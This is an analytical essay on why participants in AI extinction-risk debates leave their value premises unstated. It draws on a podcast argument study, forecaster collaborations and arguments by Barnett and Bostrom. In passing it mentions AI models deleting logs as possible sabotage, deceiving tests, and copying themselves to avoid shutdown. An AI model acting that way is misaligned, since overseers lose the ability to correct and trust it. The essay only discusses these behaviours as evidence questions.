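According to Truong and colleagues, Fran Ackermann, Colin Eden and Steve Cropper noticed that people tend to treat their goals as "good things per se" and so never put them into words. Truong and colleagues cite the three's guide to cognitive mapping in the December 2025 version of their paper. Cognitive mapping is a technique for drawing a person's reasoning as a network of causes and consequences that leads up to her goals.

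Every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, and people easily overlook the premise where their own chain stops because they have never had to defend it. A manager who is asked why faster deliveries matter might say that they keep customers, and if asked why that matters, that the firm needs the revenue. If someone then asks why the firm should survive, he may just look puzzled.

A speaker who leaves out a premise for economy knows she holds it and judges that she can skip it. But someone whose goal seems self-evident to her has never thought of it as a premise, so she would leave it out even in front of an audience that rejects it, and would find it harder to state when asked.

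The explanation works better for "human extinction would be bad" than for most of the values that divide people who argue about AI. Survival and curing disease are goals, but a limit on risk, such as one in a million, is a rule about how much of one goal to risk for another. Few people would call such a figure good in itself, and most speakers have probably never settled on one.

The evidence is also fairly thin. Ackermann and her co-authors based their observation on practical experience with mapping, and it does not show how often people omit goals or whether they omit them more than other premises. Optimists and pessimists about AI also have no common employer to give them the kind of shared goals that colleagues in an organisation usually have.

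### Overestimating how many people agree

Common ground is harder to judge on a podcast than over dinner. Anna can see whether the host nods, but she can't see the listeners, who may live in dozens of countries. Hussein (2023), in *Enthymemes, Doxa, and the Problem of Elided Syllogism*, argues that audiences fill in unstated premises from commonly held beliefs and shared cultural understandings. If Anna is wrong about what her listeners believe, they may fill in a different premise from the one she meant. She has to guess what they believe, and the easiest evidence to use is her own beliefs.

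Psychologists call the resulting error the false consensus effect. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House described it in 1977 after three questionnaire studies with a total of 504 Stanford undergraduates, according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026). In one study, 320 students each read a story that ended in a choice, estimated how many of their peers would pick each option, and then picked one themselves. On average, students who picked the first option thought that 65.7 percent of their peers would do the same, while students who picked the second put that figure at 48.5 percent. Ross and his colleagues found the same pattern in another study, when they asked students whether they would agree to wear a large advertising board.

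The effect has held up much better than many findings of that period. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues repeated two of the original stories with far larger samples. The two groups' estimates averaged 69 and 43 percent for a story about a supermarket (7,205 participants), and 72 and 49 percent for one about a traffic ticket (7,827 participants). FORRT's *Open Social Psychology*, a textbook written partly by students, describes a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests from 23 studies, which found a moderate effect.

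The false consensus effect also appears for values and forecasts. In *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect*, Choi and Cha (2019) asked 70 European American and 53 Korean undergraduates about their own views and those of college students in general. American students who supported women's liberty estimated that 73 percent of students did, while those who did not support it estimated 27 percent. The corresponding Korean estimates were 50 and 36 percent. Americans who expected a nuclear war within 20 years estimated that 53 percent of students also expected one, while those who did not expect one put the figure at 31 percent.

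This could happen because people's own choices come to mind more easily than the alternatives, and because they mostly spend time with people who resemble them. An AI researcher whose colleagues all worry about extinction, or all find the worry silly, hears an unrepresentative sample of opinion. FORRT also describes a 2024 study by Furnas and LaPira, which found that unelected political elites, such as lobbyists and journalists, had perceptions of public opinion that systematically reflected their own views. Most of Fridman's guests on AI resemble that group more than they resemble the average undergraduate.

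The word "false" may be a little unfair. The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out that a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. Someone who knew nothing else, and who thought every possible level of support equally likely, should estimate that two-thirds of people hold a view if she holds it herself and one-third if she doesn't. That gap of 33 percentage points is larger than the gaps of 26 and 24 points in the two replications. Assuming that others share one's view can therefore be reasonable, but it will still mislead anyone whose values are unusual, because she can't tell from her own opinion that she is the exception.

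On this account, Anna assumes most people share her limit of one in a million, and Ben assumes most people would accept a few percent, so neither states a limit. Each then hears the other accept the same forecast but reject what seems the obvious conclusion, and starts to suspect the other of bad faith or confusion.

One problem with using these experiments to explain omission is that false consensus is relative, as Choi and Cha emphasise. People who hold a view give higher estimates of its popularity than people who reject it, but they may still think they are in the minority. Even a speaker who thinks 70 percent of listeners share a premise has a good reason to state it, because three in ten remain to be persuaded. False consensus explains the omission only if speakers think nearly everyone shares their moral premises. That is plausible for "extinction would be bad" but much less so for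 a precise limit on acceptable risk.

### Experts who keep to the facts

Many scientists accept some version of the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging evidence. On this view, scientists may choose research topics they care about, but they should then report what the evidence shows is likely and leave voters and politicians to decide what to do about it. A researcher who follows this ideal in public will give forecasts and causal claims but no recommendations.

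This explanation is nearly the opposite of the one that Truong and colleagues infer. An expert who follows the ideal may know that her values are controversial and leave them out for that reason.

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot keep value judgments out of their work. No evidence proves a hypothesis with certainty, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner said we should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

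To apply this to AI, suppose a researcher has to classify a system as safe or dangerous, and it has a probability *p* of being dangerous. Let *D* be the harm from calling a dangerous system safe, and *F* the harm from calling a safe system dangerous. Calling the system safe has the lower expected harm only if *p* is below *F*/(*D* + *F*). If she thinks the first mistake is 99 times as bad as the second, the threshold is 1 percent. If she thinks it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. When *p* is 5 percent, she would call the system dangerous on the first view and safe on the second, given the same evidence. A listener can't tell from the word "safe" which view she used.

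Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people choose the threshold for acting on it. AI researchers do roughly this when they put a risk at 2 percent but decline to comment on whether to build the system. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the claim that it is the right one.

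Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, strengthened the case against the ideal in 2000, using the term "inductive risk" for the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. One of her examples comes from research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which contained cancers. Calling a borderline slide malignant raises the chance that regulators will be too strict, while calling it benign raises the chance that people will be exposed to harm. A pathologist has to choose before anyone can calculate a probability. Someone who tests AI models faces a similar problem when a model deletes a log file and she has to record the deletion as sabotage or a mistake.

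Douglas and Rudner may be right that experts cannot avoid value judgements, but experts who believe they should avoid them will still talk as if they could. That belief would explain why a scientist gives the probability of a harm without saying how high a probability is acceptable. It explains less about Anna, because she went on to say that development should stop, which is already a value judgement.

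### Answering the question that was asked

An interview guest who is asked "How likely is it that AI kills everyone?" will probably give a number and some reasons for it. That is an ordinary, cooperative answer, so we cannot learn much from it about her attitude to values. If the host had asked what chance of extinction she would accept in return for a cure for cancer, she would have had to reveal at least one value or refuse to answer.

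Matthew Cronin and Laurie Weingart, who study conflict in teams, say that if you ask someone what she is trying to do, she will probably give you a conclusion. She is more likely to reveal her assumptions if you ask what she intends to change and how that would achieve her objectives. Truong and colleagues quote this passage in the December 2025 version.

Some evidence suggests that the interview format is only part of the explanation for this podcast. In the September 2026 version, Truong and colleagues say that Fridman consistently probes his guests' value judgements as well as the technical basis of their beliefs. The share of evaluative premises, stated and unstated together, also varies by subject even though the host is the same. It is about 26 percent in the dispute over AI and human relationships and 17 percent in the one over extinction, though Fridman may ask different questions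 about companionship than about extinction.

Truong and colleagues count it as an advantage that Fridman is "a point of constancy" in the data, which makes guests easier to compare. But having no second interviewer to compare him with also makes his influence hard to measure. The summaries leave out his side of the conversation, so readers can't tell from them whether guests stated values mainly when he asked.

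### Which speakers leave out more

Differences between groups of speakers could help to choose among these explanations. In the December 2025 version, Truong and colleagues found more moral premises in technology executives' arguments than in academics', but the extra premises were all implicit, and the two groups stated about equally many. This result does not support the value-free ideal as an explanation, because the ideal is about what scientists say and so predicts that academics will state fewer values than executives.

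The ideal could still influence which conclusions academics draw. Unlike a conclusion about what is possible, a recommendation needs a value to support it. If executives make recommendations more often than academics do, the study's models will find more gaps to fill in executives' arguments, even if both groups are equally open about their values. Comparing only arguments that end in a recommendation would show whether this happened.

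Pessimists had a smaller share of implicit premises in the December 2025 version, but the difference disappeared in the September 2026 version, which compares arguments while holding constant the topic and the speaker's profession, gender and date of appearance. Economy could have explained the earlier difference, since pessimists who expect resistance would spell out more of their reasoning. In the later version, the implicit share was 1.3 percentage points higher in pessimistic arguments than in neutral ones, and 1.4 points higher in optimistic arguments. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Pessimistic and optimistic arguments also had a similar mix of premise types. The clearest difference was in length, since pessimistic arguments contained about half a premise more than neutral ones, and a typical argument contains five.

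These results do not support the suspicion that one camp hides its reasoning more than the other. They are less informative about values in particular, because one measure counts implicit premises of every type and the other counts evaluative premises whether or not the speaker stated them. A camp could leave out most of its values while stating nearly all of its causal claims, and neither measure would show it.

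### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations disagree about what would get a speaker to state a value that she usually leaves out.

| Explanation | Why she omits the value | What would bring it out |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | She thinks listeners already accept it | An audience she expects to object |
| Self-evident goals | She has never thought of it as a premise | Someone asking why the outcome matters |
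| False consensus | She overestimates how many people accept it | Learning how many people reject it |
| Value-free ideal | She thinks experts should not express it | Speaking as a citizen instead of an expert |
| Setting | Nobody asked | A direct question |

One way to test why speakers leave their values out is to compare how the same researchers make the same argument, within a few months, to allies, to opponents and to a parliamentary committee. If they stated their limits on acceptable risk only to the opponents, that would suggest they omit values for economy when they expect listeners to share them. If they left the limits out everywhere, they might be misjudging their audiences or might never have noticed the premise. Repeat appearances on the Lex Fridman podcast would be a less useful comparison because the host is the same and many of the listeners presumably are too.

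Natural comparisons like this are hard to interpret because a committee hearing changes the audience, the speaker's role and the questions at once. An experiment could vary them separately by asking a few hundred AI scientists to explain whether development should continue, and randomly assigning each one an audience, a role and an opening question. Before speaking, each scientist would privately write down the highest chance of extinction she would accept and estimate how many people in the audience would accept the same limit. Audience members would also report the highest chance they would accept.

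If a scientist left out her limit and correctly estimated that nearly everyone shared it, she was probably saving words. If she guessed that 95 percent shared it and the true figure was 30 percent, false consensus would be the better explanation. If she expected most of the audience to disagree and still said nothing, she was probably following a professional norm or being tactful. Some of the scientists would probably be unable to write down any limit, so an analyst who searched their arguments for an unstated one would be looking for a view they did not have.

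## The view that the values are shared and the dispute lies elsewhere

Almost nobody who argues about AI wants humanity to go extinct. If the only value a speaker leaves unstated is that extinction would be terrible, the omission does no harm, and people trying to understand the dispute should examine forecasts and mechanisms instead. Truong and colleagues took roughly this view in December 2025, concluding that neither the dispute over extinction nor the one over jobs involves significant disagreement about moral values.

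The best argument for this view is that opponents tend to attack a speaker's forecast rather than the unstated value behind it. Someone who rejected that value could easily reply by accepting the forecast and asking what would be so bad about it, but optimists on the Lex Fridman podcast hardly ever do this. In the September 2026 version of their paper, Truong and colleagues list the causal arguments that each side uses about existential risk and count the reasoning chains behind each one. The most common optimistic argument, with ten chains, is that current AI is not on a credible path to superintelligence any time soon. The argument that the danger lies in human misuse has eight chains, and the argument that machines lack the evolved drives that make people want to dominate has six.

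The optimistic side of the list covers about 100 chains. In only one does the guest argue that extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction caused by a biological catastrophe that killed everything on Earth. In a few others, the guest is content for machines to carry on Earth's legacy after biological humans have gone. Some guests may hold such views and keep quiet out of tact, but tact is unlikely to explain numbers this lopsided.

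People who share values can still have a long and bitter dispute. Two doctors who both want a patient to live can disagree for weeks about whether to operate, without either needing to doubt the other's intentions.

### Finding the point where two arguments part

The podcast study by Truong and colleagues tests the idea by pairing every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one. In the December 2025 version, 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk made 1,118 pairs. Language models read the arguments behind both conclusions in each pair and judged that they really disagreed in 1,072 cases. The models then listed the conflicting premises and checked whether each conflict depended on an earlier one.

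A root divergence is a disagreement that doesn't depend on any other. For example, two people may disagree about whether governments should restrict AI research only because they disagree about whether engineers can control AI. The disagreement about control is then the root divergence, and settling it would also end the disagreement about restrictions.

The study's main example is the dispute between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. In the December 2025 version, LeCun expects progress to be gradual, sees no reason why intelligence should bring a desire to dominate, and points out that engineers made jet engines safe through decades of small improvements. Yampolskiy argues that a single failure could be irreversible, that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, and that no test can rule out deception by the system. The models traced the dispute to one pair of premises, LeCun's that designers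 can control how AI behaves and Yampolskiy's that controlling a superintelligence is fundamentally impossible, and labelled the conflict factual.

That diagnosis is believable. Most of Yampolskiy's other worries would shrink if he came to think that good design could control such a system, and LeCun would find little reassurance in the history of jet engines if he came to think that nothing could control it.

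But this comparison could not have revealed a conflict of values, because only Yampolskiy's chain has moral premises in the December 2025 version and neither chain has any in the later one. Truong and colleagues infer that both men regard extinction as unacceptable. This is probably correct, but the comparison of premises does not test it.

Interpreting the results also requires knowing how many roots of each type to expect by chance, so Truong and colleagues calculate a base rate. For each pair, they calculate what share of both speakers' combined premises belongs to each type, and then they average these shares over all the pairs. LeCun and Yampolskiy have 43 premises between them in the December 2025 version, of which 20 are factual and five are moral. If conflicts fell on premises at random, this pair's root would be factual 47 percent of the time and moral 12 percent of the time.

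### What the comparisons found

The table gives the September 2026 results for root divergences, in percent.

| Type | Existential risk: roots | Base rate | Jobs: roots | Base rate | Companionship: roots | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | 11.1 | 16.6 | 6.7 | 15.8 | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Causal | 40.1 | 28.6 | 37.8 | 29.0 | 42.3 | 24.0 |
| Forecast | 25.7 | 10.7 | 47.8 | 18.9 | 10.7 | 12.1 |
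| Factual | 19.0 | 38.6 | 7.5 | 33.8 | 6.9 | 34.2 |
| Definitional | 4.0 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 10.4 | 4.1 |

On existential risk and jobs, the speakers mostly disagree about what causes what and what will happen. Compared with the base rate, disagreements rooted in values are about two-thirds as common on existential risk and less than half as common on jobs.

The existential-risk figures cover 7,477 pairs but only 193 conclusions, so one guest with an unusual opinion can appear in a hundred pairs. Truong and colleagues allow for this by resampling the conclusions instead of the pairs. The shortfall in evaluative roots on existential risk is 5.4 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.7 to 7.9), so a few guests with unusual opinions are unlikely to explain it.

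The shortfall almost disappears when the count includes all conflicts, not just the roots. Evaluative conflicts then make up 16.1 percent of conflicts on existential risk, against the same base rate of 16.6 percent. So they are about as common as expected, but the models more often classified them as depending on something else. This partly supports the shared-values view, since someone who thinks AI doom is a fantasy will naturally also think it is wrong to restrict research because of it. On jobs, evaluative conflicts are scarce by either count.

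In the December 2025 version, moral premises were the root of 1.23 percent of the disagreements about existential risk (about 13 pairs), against a base rate of 15.1 percent. They were the root of none of the 39 disagreements about jobs. The existential-risk figure therefore rose ninefold in nine months, from one-twelfth of the base rate to two-thirds of it.

Several changes probably contributed. The earlier version allowed each pair only one root, so a value conflict counted only if the models classified it as the primary source of the disagreement. The later version can trace one dispute to several conflicts, as it does for Sam Altman and Ray Dalio. It also covers nearly three times as many conclusions about existential risk.

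The evaluative category also grew wider, so the newer figure overstates moral conflict in the ordinary sense. The models labelled 11 conflicts about existential risk with labels outside the five types, and Truong and colleagues reassigned these by hand, seven of them to the evaluative type. At least two of the seven are disputes that people could have even if they shared every moral value. In one, the chemist Lee Cronin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom disagree about whether anyone can validly assign probabilities to such a catastrophe. In the other, Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether the argument for AI risk is coherent and open to disproof.

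The base rate counts premises like "humanity being destroyed is bad", which hardly any speaker would contradict and which can therefore hardly ever be a root. This weakness matters most for the earlier version. Without Yampolskiy's five moral premises, the moral base rate for his pair with LeCun would fall from 12 percent to zero. The more truisms the models added, the rarer value conflicts would look by comparison. The September 2026 figures are less affected, because the speakers themselves stated more than half of the evaluative premises.

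The models may also be biased towards causal explanations. In the December 2025 version, Truong and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Koçak, Puranam and Yegin, in which language models identified the sources of conflicts in short written scenarios nearly as well as people did, but attributed them to differences in causal beliefs too often. That experiment used older models, but the two worker models in the September 2026 version still disagreed about the type of conflict roughly 15 percent of the time when they found the same conflict about existential risk. If the models leaned modestly towards "causal" in the doubtful cases, that could explain much of a 5-point shortfall.

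The comparisons reveal more about where the stated disagreements lie. In the December 2025 version, Truong and colleagues grouped the causal conflicts about existential risk into 12 themes and found the same tension in all of them. Optimists tend to treat AI as something engineers design, while pessimists treat it as something that emerges from training with unplanned properties. On jobs, 70 percent of the causal conflicts were about whether earlier waves of automation are a reliable guide to this one.

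Evidence about past automation could narrow the dispute over jobs. An experiment that would settle whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous is much harder to imagine, and the researchers class that question as one that evidence can do little to resolve. People with the same values may therefore keep disagreeing about extinction for a very long time.

### A debate in which values do conflict

The companionship debate is about whether relationships between people and AI systems are good for us. Evaluative conflicts make up 33.4 percent of all conflicts in this debate, against a base rate of 25.6 percent. The difference is not statistically significant, since the interval runs from 4.8 points below the base rate to 20.6 points above it. The interval is wide because the analysis includes only 59 conclusions, which form 255 disagreeing pairs. Among root conflicts alone, evaluative conflicts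 make up 29.6 percent, and causal ones are more common.

Truong and colleagues examine arguments made in this debate by Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Kuyda and Huberman's values conflict openly.

The arguments for and against AI companions show how such a conflict arises. Optimists most often argue that companions reduce loneliness among people who lack human company. Pessimists reply that companions will replace human partners, or that a simulated friend lacks the consciousness and shared mortality that give real friendship its depth.

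A widower might talk to a chatbot every evening and feel less lonely. An optimist and a pessimist could agree about his mood, how many friends he sees and how the software works. The optimist would call this a clear benefit. The pessimist might answer that comfort from something that does not care about him is a poor thing to want for anyone, and further measurements of his mood would not change her mind.

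A similar case is harder to construct for extinction. If a pessimist proved that AI would kill everyone next year, nearly every optimist on the podcast would at least want to prevent it. The more realistic disagreement is over what to do about a small or uncertain chance of extinction, and the relevant values there concern limits and trade-offs.

### Mistaking silence for agreement

Critics could object that the shared-values view mistakes silence for agreement. If two people never mention how much risk they would accept, a comparison of their arguments will find no conflict about it, even if they privately disagree. The podcast study guards against this by including unstated premises in its chains, so a value can enter the comparison even if the speaker never mentioned it. The same procedure also finds plenty of value conflict over companionship, which shows that it can detect at least some.

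The strength of the first defence depends on whether the speakers agree about the facts. Suppose two people both put the chance of extinction at 2 percent, but one concludes that we should stop and the other that we should carry on. The weakest premises that complete their arguments are "if the chance is 2 percent, we should stop" and "if the chance is 2 percent, we should carry on". These contradict each other, so even the most cautious reconstruction would expose a conflict of values.

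Suppose the second person thinks the chance is one in ten million. His missing premise becomes "if the chance is one in ten million, we should carry on", which the first person might accept. Even if one of them would refuse any risk above one in a million and the other would tolerate 5 percent, the reconstructed arguments would differ only in their forecasts.

So premises added at minimum strength don't have to match across speakers, but they will rarely clash when the speakers start from different facts. The podcast study pairs optimists with pessimists, and the two nearly always start from different facts about existential risk. A stronger premise, such as the one about harm to many people that the models added to Dalio's argument, could still produce a clash, but that clash would depend on how strong a premise the analyst chose.

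The definition of a root raises the same difficulty. A root is a conflict that would remain if the others were settled. To find out whether a conflict of values is a root of the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy, we would need to know what each would recommend if they agreed on, say, a 2 percent chance of losing control, and we can't tell that from their arguments.

Differences of weight are even harder to detect. An evaluative premise in the study has the form "X is good" or "X is bad", so Anna and Ben from the earlier example would both receive "extinction is bad" and "curing diseases is good". No premise of that form records that Anna gives extinction far more weight than Ben does. In the December 2025 version, Truong and colleagues do criticise older methods of mapping people's reasoning for assuming that everyone evaluates outcomes alike, and note that people may rank the same goals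 differently.

A difference in how much weight speakers give their values can show up if one of them states it as a comparison. For instance, five chains in the September 2026 version include the argument that threats such as nuclear weapons and climate change deserve attention before AI takeover does. But this is mostly a claim about which threat is more likely, and it doesn't show how much extinction risk the speaker would accept in exchange for new medicines.

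The second defence shows that the models can recognise a clash of values when the speakers state it. Unstated differences are harder to detect, and the companionship debate does not test whether the models can do so. Researchers could test this by recruiting people who have privately written down very different limits on acceptable risk, interviewing them about AI without asking for those limits, and running the transcripts through the same models. If the models found the difference in most pairs, the low figure for existential risk would be much more convincing. For now, the study is good evidence that guests mostly argue about mechanisms and forecasts, but weak evidence that they would agree about what to do if those questions were settled.

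### Forecasters who argued for eight weeks

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them work on the disagreement for eight weeks, a format known as an adversarial collaboration. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. The 11 concerned participants were specialists whom the institute found through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

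Sceptics and concerned participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among sceptics and fell from 25 to 20 percent among concerned participants. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than the sceptics' arguments.

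Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement:

- how long it will take for AI to far surpass people at everything relevant
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
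- how well society will respond

All four are about what will happen or how things work, which fits the podcast results.

The groups came much closer on a broader question, which asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, halve the human population or lead to very low human wellbeing in the next thousand years. The concerned group's median was 40 percent and the sceptics' was 30 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

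Some sceptics also volunteered views about acceptable risk, which people almost never do in the other evidence. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. These sceptics took catastrophe seriously, and they sound as if they could have agreed with the concerned group about policy at any forecast above 1 percent.

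But the remarks come from a handful of participants, and Rosenberg and colleagues do not report a limit for each person. The sceptics' median forecast was also only about 0.12 percent, and a person can find a 1 percent risk intolerable but accept one that low. However, one sceptic did call the overall risk "far too high considering the stakes".

Disagreements about values had few chances to come up in the project. The institute chose the two groups because they disagreed about a probability, and it decided in advance what would count as a catastrophe. It then asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. A disagreement about how much risk is acceptable cannot be a crux in this sense, because resolving it would not change anyone's forecast.

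Values did come up, though only marginally. In a note on the question about AI displacing humans, the Forecasting Research Institute says that some participants would not necessarily regard this as a bad outcome. Two forecasters could therefore give the same date and have opposite feelings about it. A reader of the Institute's summary asked whether the question covered people who slowly turn themselves into AIs, or who carefully choose AI successors that share their values.

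The groups also differed over which kinds of argument to believe. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting and wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. That difference would probably count as evaluative under the podcast study's September 2026 definitions. It may also help explain why the search for cruxes achieved so little. One of the best candidates was whether evaluators would find that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

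Failure to converge does not show that the two sides have hidden moral differences, since people who argue over purely technical questions often finish close to where they started. Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, treats the limits of adversarial collaboration as a subject in itself, and scholars in other fields have encountered them too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of the participants it covers described some change of belief, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers.

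The two forecasts are so far apart that values may hardly matter to the practical dispute between these groups. In the calculation used earlier for Anna and Ben, the limit on the ratio of loss to benefit is 4 at the concerned group's 20 percent chance of catastrophe and about 832 at the sceptics' 0.12 percent. Anyone whose ratio lies between those limits should oppose building if they accept the concerned group's forecast and support it if they accept the sceptics'. Ben's ratio is 20, so if he believed the concerned group he would want to stop, as Anna does.

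At the 2 percent that he and Anna started with, their values would divide them again.

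## The view that the silence hides a dispute over whose survival matters

In the earlier example, Anna counts everyone who might ever live. If AI systems could one day have feelings and plans of their own, she has to decide whether "everyone" includes them. If it does, a future where machines have replaced us might contain as many worthwhile lives as one where we survive, and she would need a new reason to want development to stop.

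Some people in the debate think that unstated differences about whose survival matters account for much of the disagreement about AI risk. Two speakers can both say that human extinction would be bad, when one means the deaths of eight billion people and the other means the end of the species. An AI catastrophe might cause both, so the speakers may never notice the difference. But they could disagree about how much delay or danger to accept to prevent such a catastrophe.

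### Why an AI takeover differs from an asteroid

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, aimed his version of this view at effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them want to delay advanced AI, and he thinks they usually present the case for delay as straightforward utilitarian reasoning. Utilitarians judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce and count everyone's wellbeing equally.

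The usual case borrows an argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". Bostrom argued that the universe has room for an enormous number of happy lives, so every year before we spread into space wastes a great many of them. A catastrophe that ended civilisation would lose all of them, so he concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than about speed. Bostrom coined the phrase for the cost of delayed expansion into space, but later writers often use it for the loss from a failed one, as the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* explains.

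Suppose that conditions will allow a civilisation to flourish for another billion years, and that each year would be equally valuable. Starting ten years late would lose one hundred-millionth of the total value. Lowering the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point would save a hundredth of the total in expectation, as much as a delay of ten million years would lose. In this calculation, the people who would die while waiting for new medicines count for almost nothing.

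Barnett's argument goes roughly like this:

1. If we accept the reasoning about astronomical waste, preventing the loss of the whole future is worth almost any delay.
2. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would cause that loss, because nobody would be left to build anything.
3. AI systems that killed or overpowered us would still exist afterwards, and they could build a civilisation of their own across the galaxy.
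4. A utilitarian who counts all minds equally cannot assume that this civilisation would be worth less than ours just because its members are not human.
5. The reasoning about astronomical waste therefore supports delaying AI only with the help of another premise, which speakers rarely state.

Barnett thinks the missing premise is usually a preference for the human species as such. He calls this preference speciesist, a word philosophers first used for people who discount an animal's suffering because of its species.

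He thinks extinction would be a disaster for the people who died. But if their deaths are the reason for caution, he argues, we also have to count what people alive today would lose by waiting. In reply to a critic, he supposed that the risk of extinction is 2 percent and that a ten-year pause would halve it. About 68 million people would die in each year of the pause, or 680 million in total, 8.3 percent of the world's population. The one-point reduction in risk would save 1 percent of the population in expectation.

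The example assumes that AI would otherwise have saved all 680 million of those people, starting immediately, which is very generous to AI. The critic accepted the arithmetic for anyone who gives no weight to future lives, but expected a pause to lower the risk by notably more than one percentage point a year. If so, the pause would save more of the people alive today than would die because of the delay. This part of the argument therefore depends on a forecast as well as a value.

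### Reasons to prefer a human future

Critics replied that AI systems might have no moral value. If the systems had no experiences, a utilitarian would value a galaxy full of them no more than a galaxy full of rocks. Barnett answered that effective altruists rarely make this argument in print, and that many of them think a machine running the right kind of program would be conscious. He thought our ignorance was symmetrical, since an AI civilisation could be much better or much worse than ours, and he recommended suspending judgement.

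A utilitarian who maximises expected value cannot really do that, because she has to act on some estimate. Let *v* be the expected value of an AI civilisation as a fraction of the value of a human one, so that a takeover loses 1 − *v* of the future's value. In the billion-year example, a ten-year delay that lowers the chance of a takeover by one percentage point saves 0.01 × (1 − *v*) of that value and loses 0.00000001 of it. The delay is worthwhile if *v* is below 0.999999.

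Someone might think there is a one in a thousand chance that the machines would feel nothing, and that otherwise their civilisation would be exactly as good as ours. For her, *v* is 0.999, and she should favour the delay even if she has no preference for humans. Barnett can reply that the machines might also be happier or kinder than we are, which would raise *v*. But if *v* rises above 1, a strict utilitarian has a reason to welcome the takeover. She would be indifferent between the two civilisations only if the symmetry he describes were almost perfect.

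Other critics argued that we can judge a future only by our own values, and that AI systems would probably not share them, so a universe under their control would be worse by the only standard we have. Barnett asked whose values "ours" were, since an individual, the current generation and the whole species may want different things. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the argument sounds. He also pointed out that people will build these systems and train them on human data, and that every generation already hands the world to successors who do not fully share its values. A critic replied that our children share our genes and culture, so much more of what we value survives when the world passes to them.

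Better evidence about AI systems' goals could narrow this disagreement, because how far these systems will come to resemble us is partly a factual question. It would not sway the commenter who simply preferred a continuing human civilisation to an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Barnett did not call that preference unreasonable. He thinks no moral view is objectively more reasonable than another, and is himself partial to his family, his friends and many other people now alive. He objected to people who rely on the preference but present their conclusion as impartial arithmetic. Once they state the preference, an opponent can ask how many deaths from delay they would accept for its sake.

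Barnett doubted that most people would accept many sacrifices for the survival of the species. He imagined a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another 100 years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone alive gets two hellish years and a painful death, and a new set of humans takes over. He suspected that most people would choose the utopia, even though it ends in human extinction. They probably would, but this shows only that there are some sacrifices they would not make for the species. The living fare so differently in the two futures that we can't infer from the choice whether people would give up, say, a decade of medical progress.

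As with Ray Dalio's argument about jobs, several different premises would fill the gap that Barnett identified. The people who replied to him cited the possibility that AI minds are empty, the fact that AI values will probably differ from ours, obligations that we inherit from past generations and owe to future ones, and a plain preference for humans. Anyone could hold one of these and reject the others. Barnett showed that the usual case for delay is incomplete, but not that most of its supporters complete it with a preference for their own species.

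To find out, one could ask a supporter whether she would still want the delay if she were certain that the machines would be conscious, happy and kind. If she said yes, she might have the preference Barnett describes, or she might think it wrong to risk killing eight billion people, whoever comes after them.

### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes up the other half of Barnett's argument, the interests of people who already exist. He distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which considers only existing people, from an impersonal perspective, which also considers everyone who might come to exist. He adopts the first, leaves the second for future work, and sets aside the moral status of digital minds. He therefore states explicitly his central premise about whose interests count, which is unusual in this debate.

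Bostrom argues that people who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette forget that we are already dying. About 170,000 people die every day. He prefers to compare building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, which has a probability of *x*, everyone dies at once. Launching increases life expectancy when

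(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

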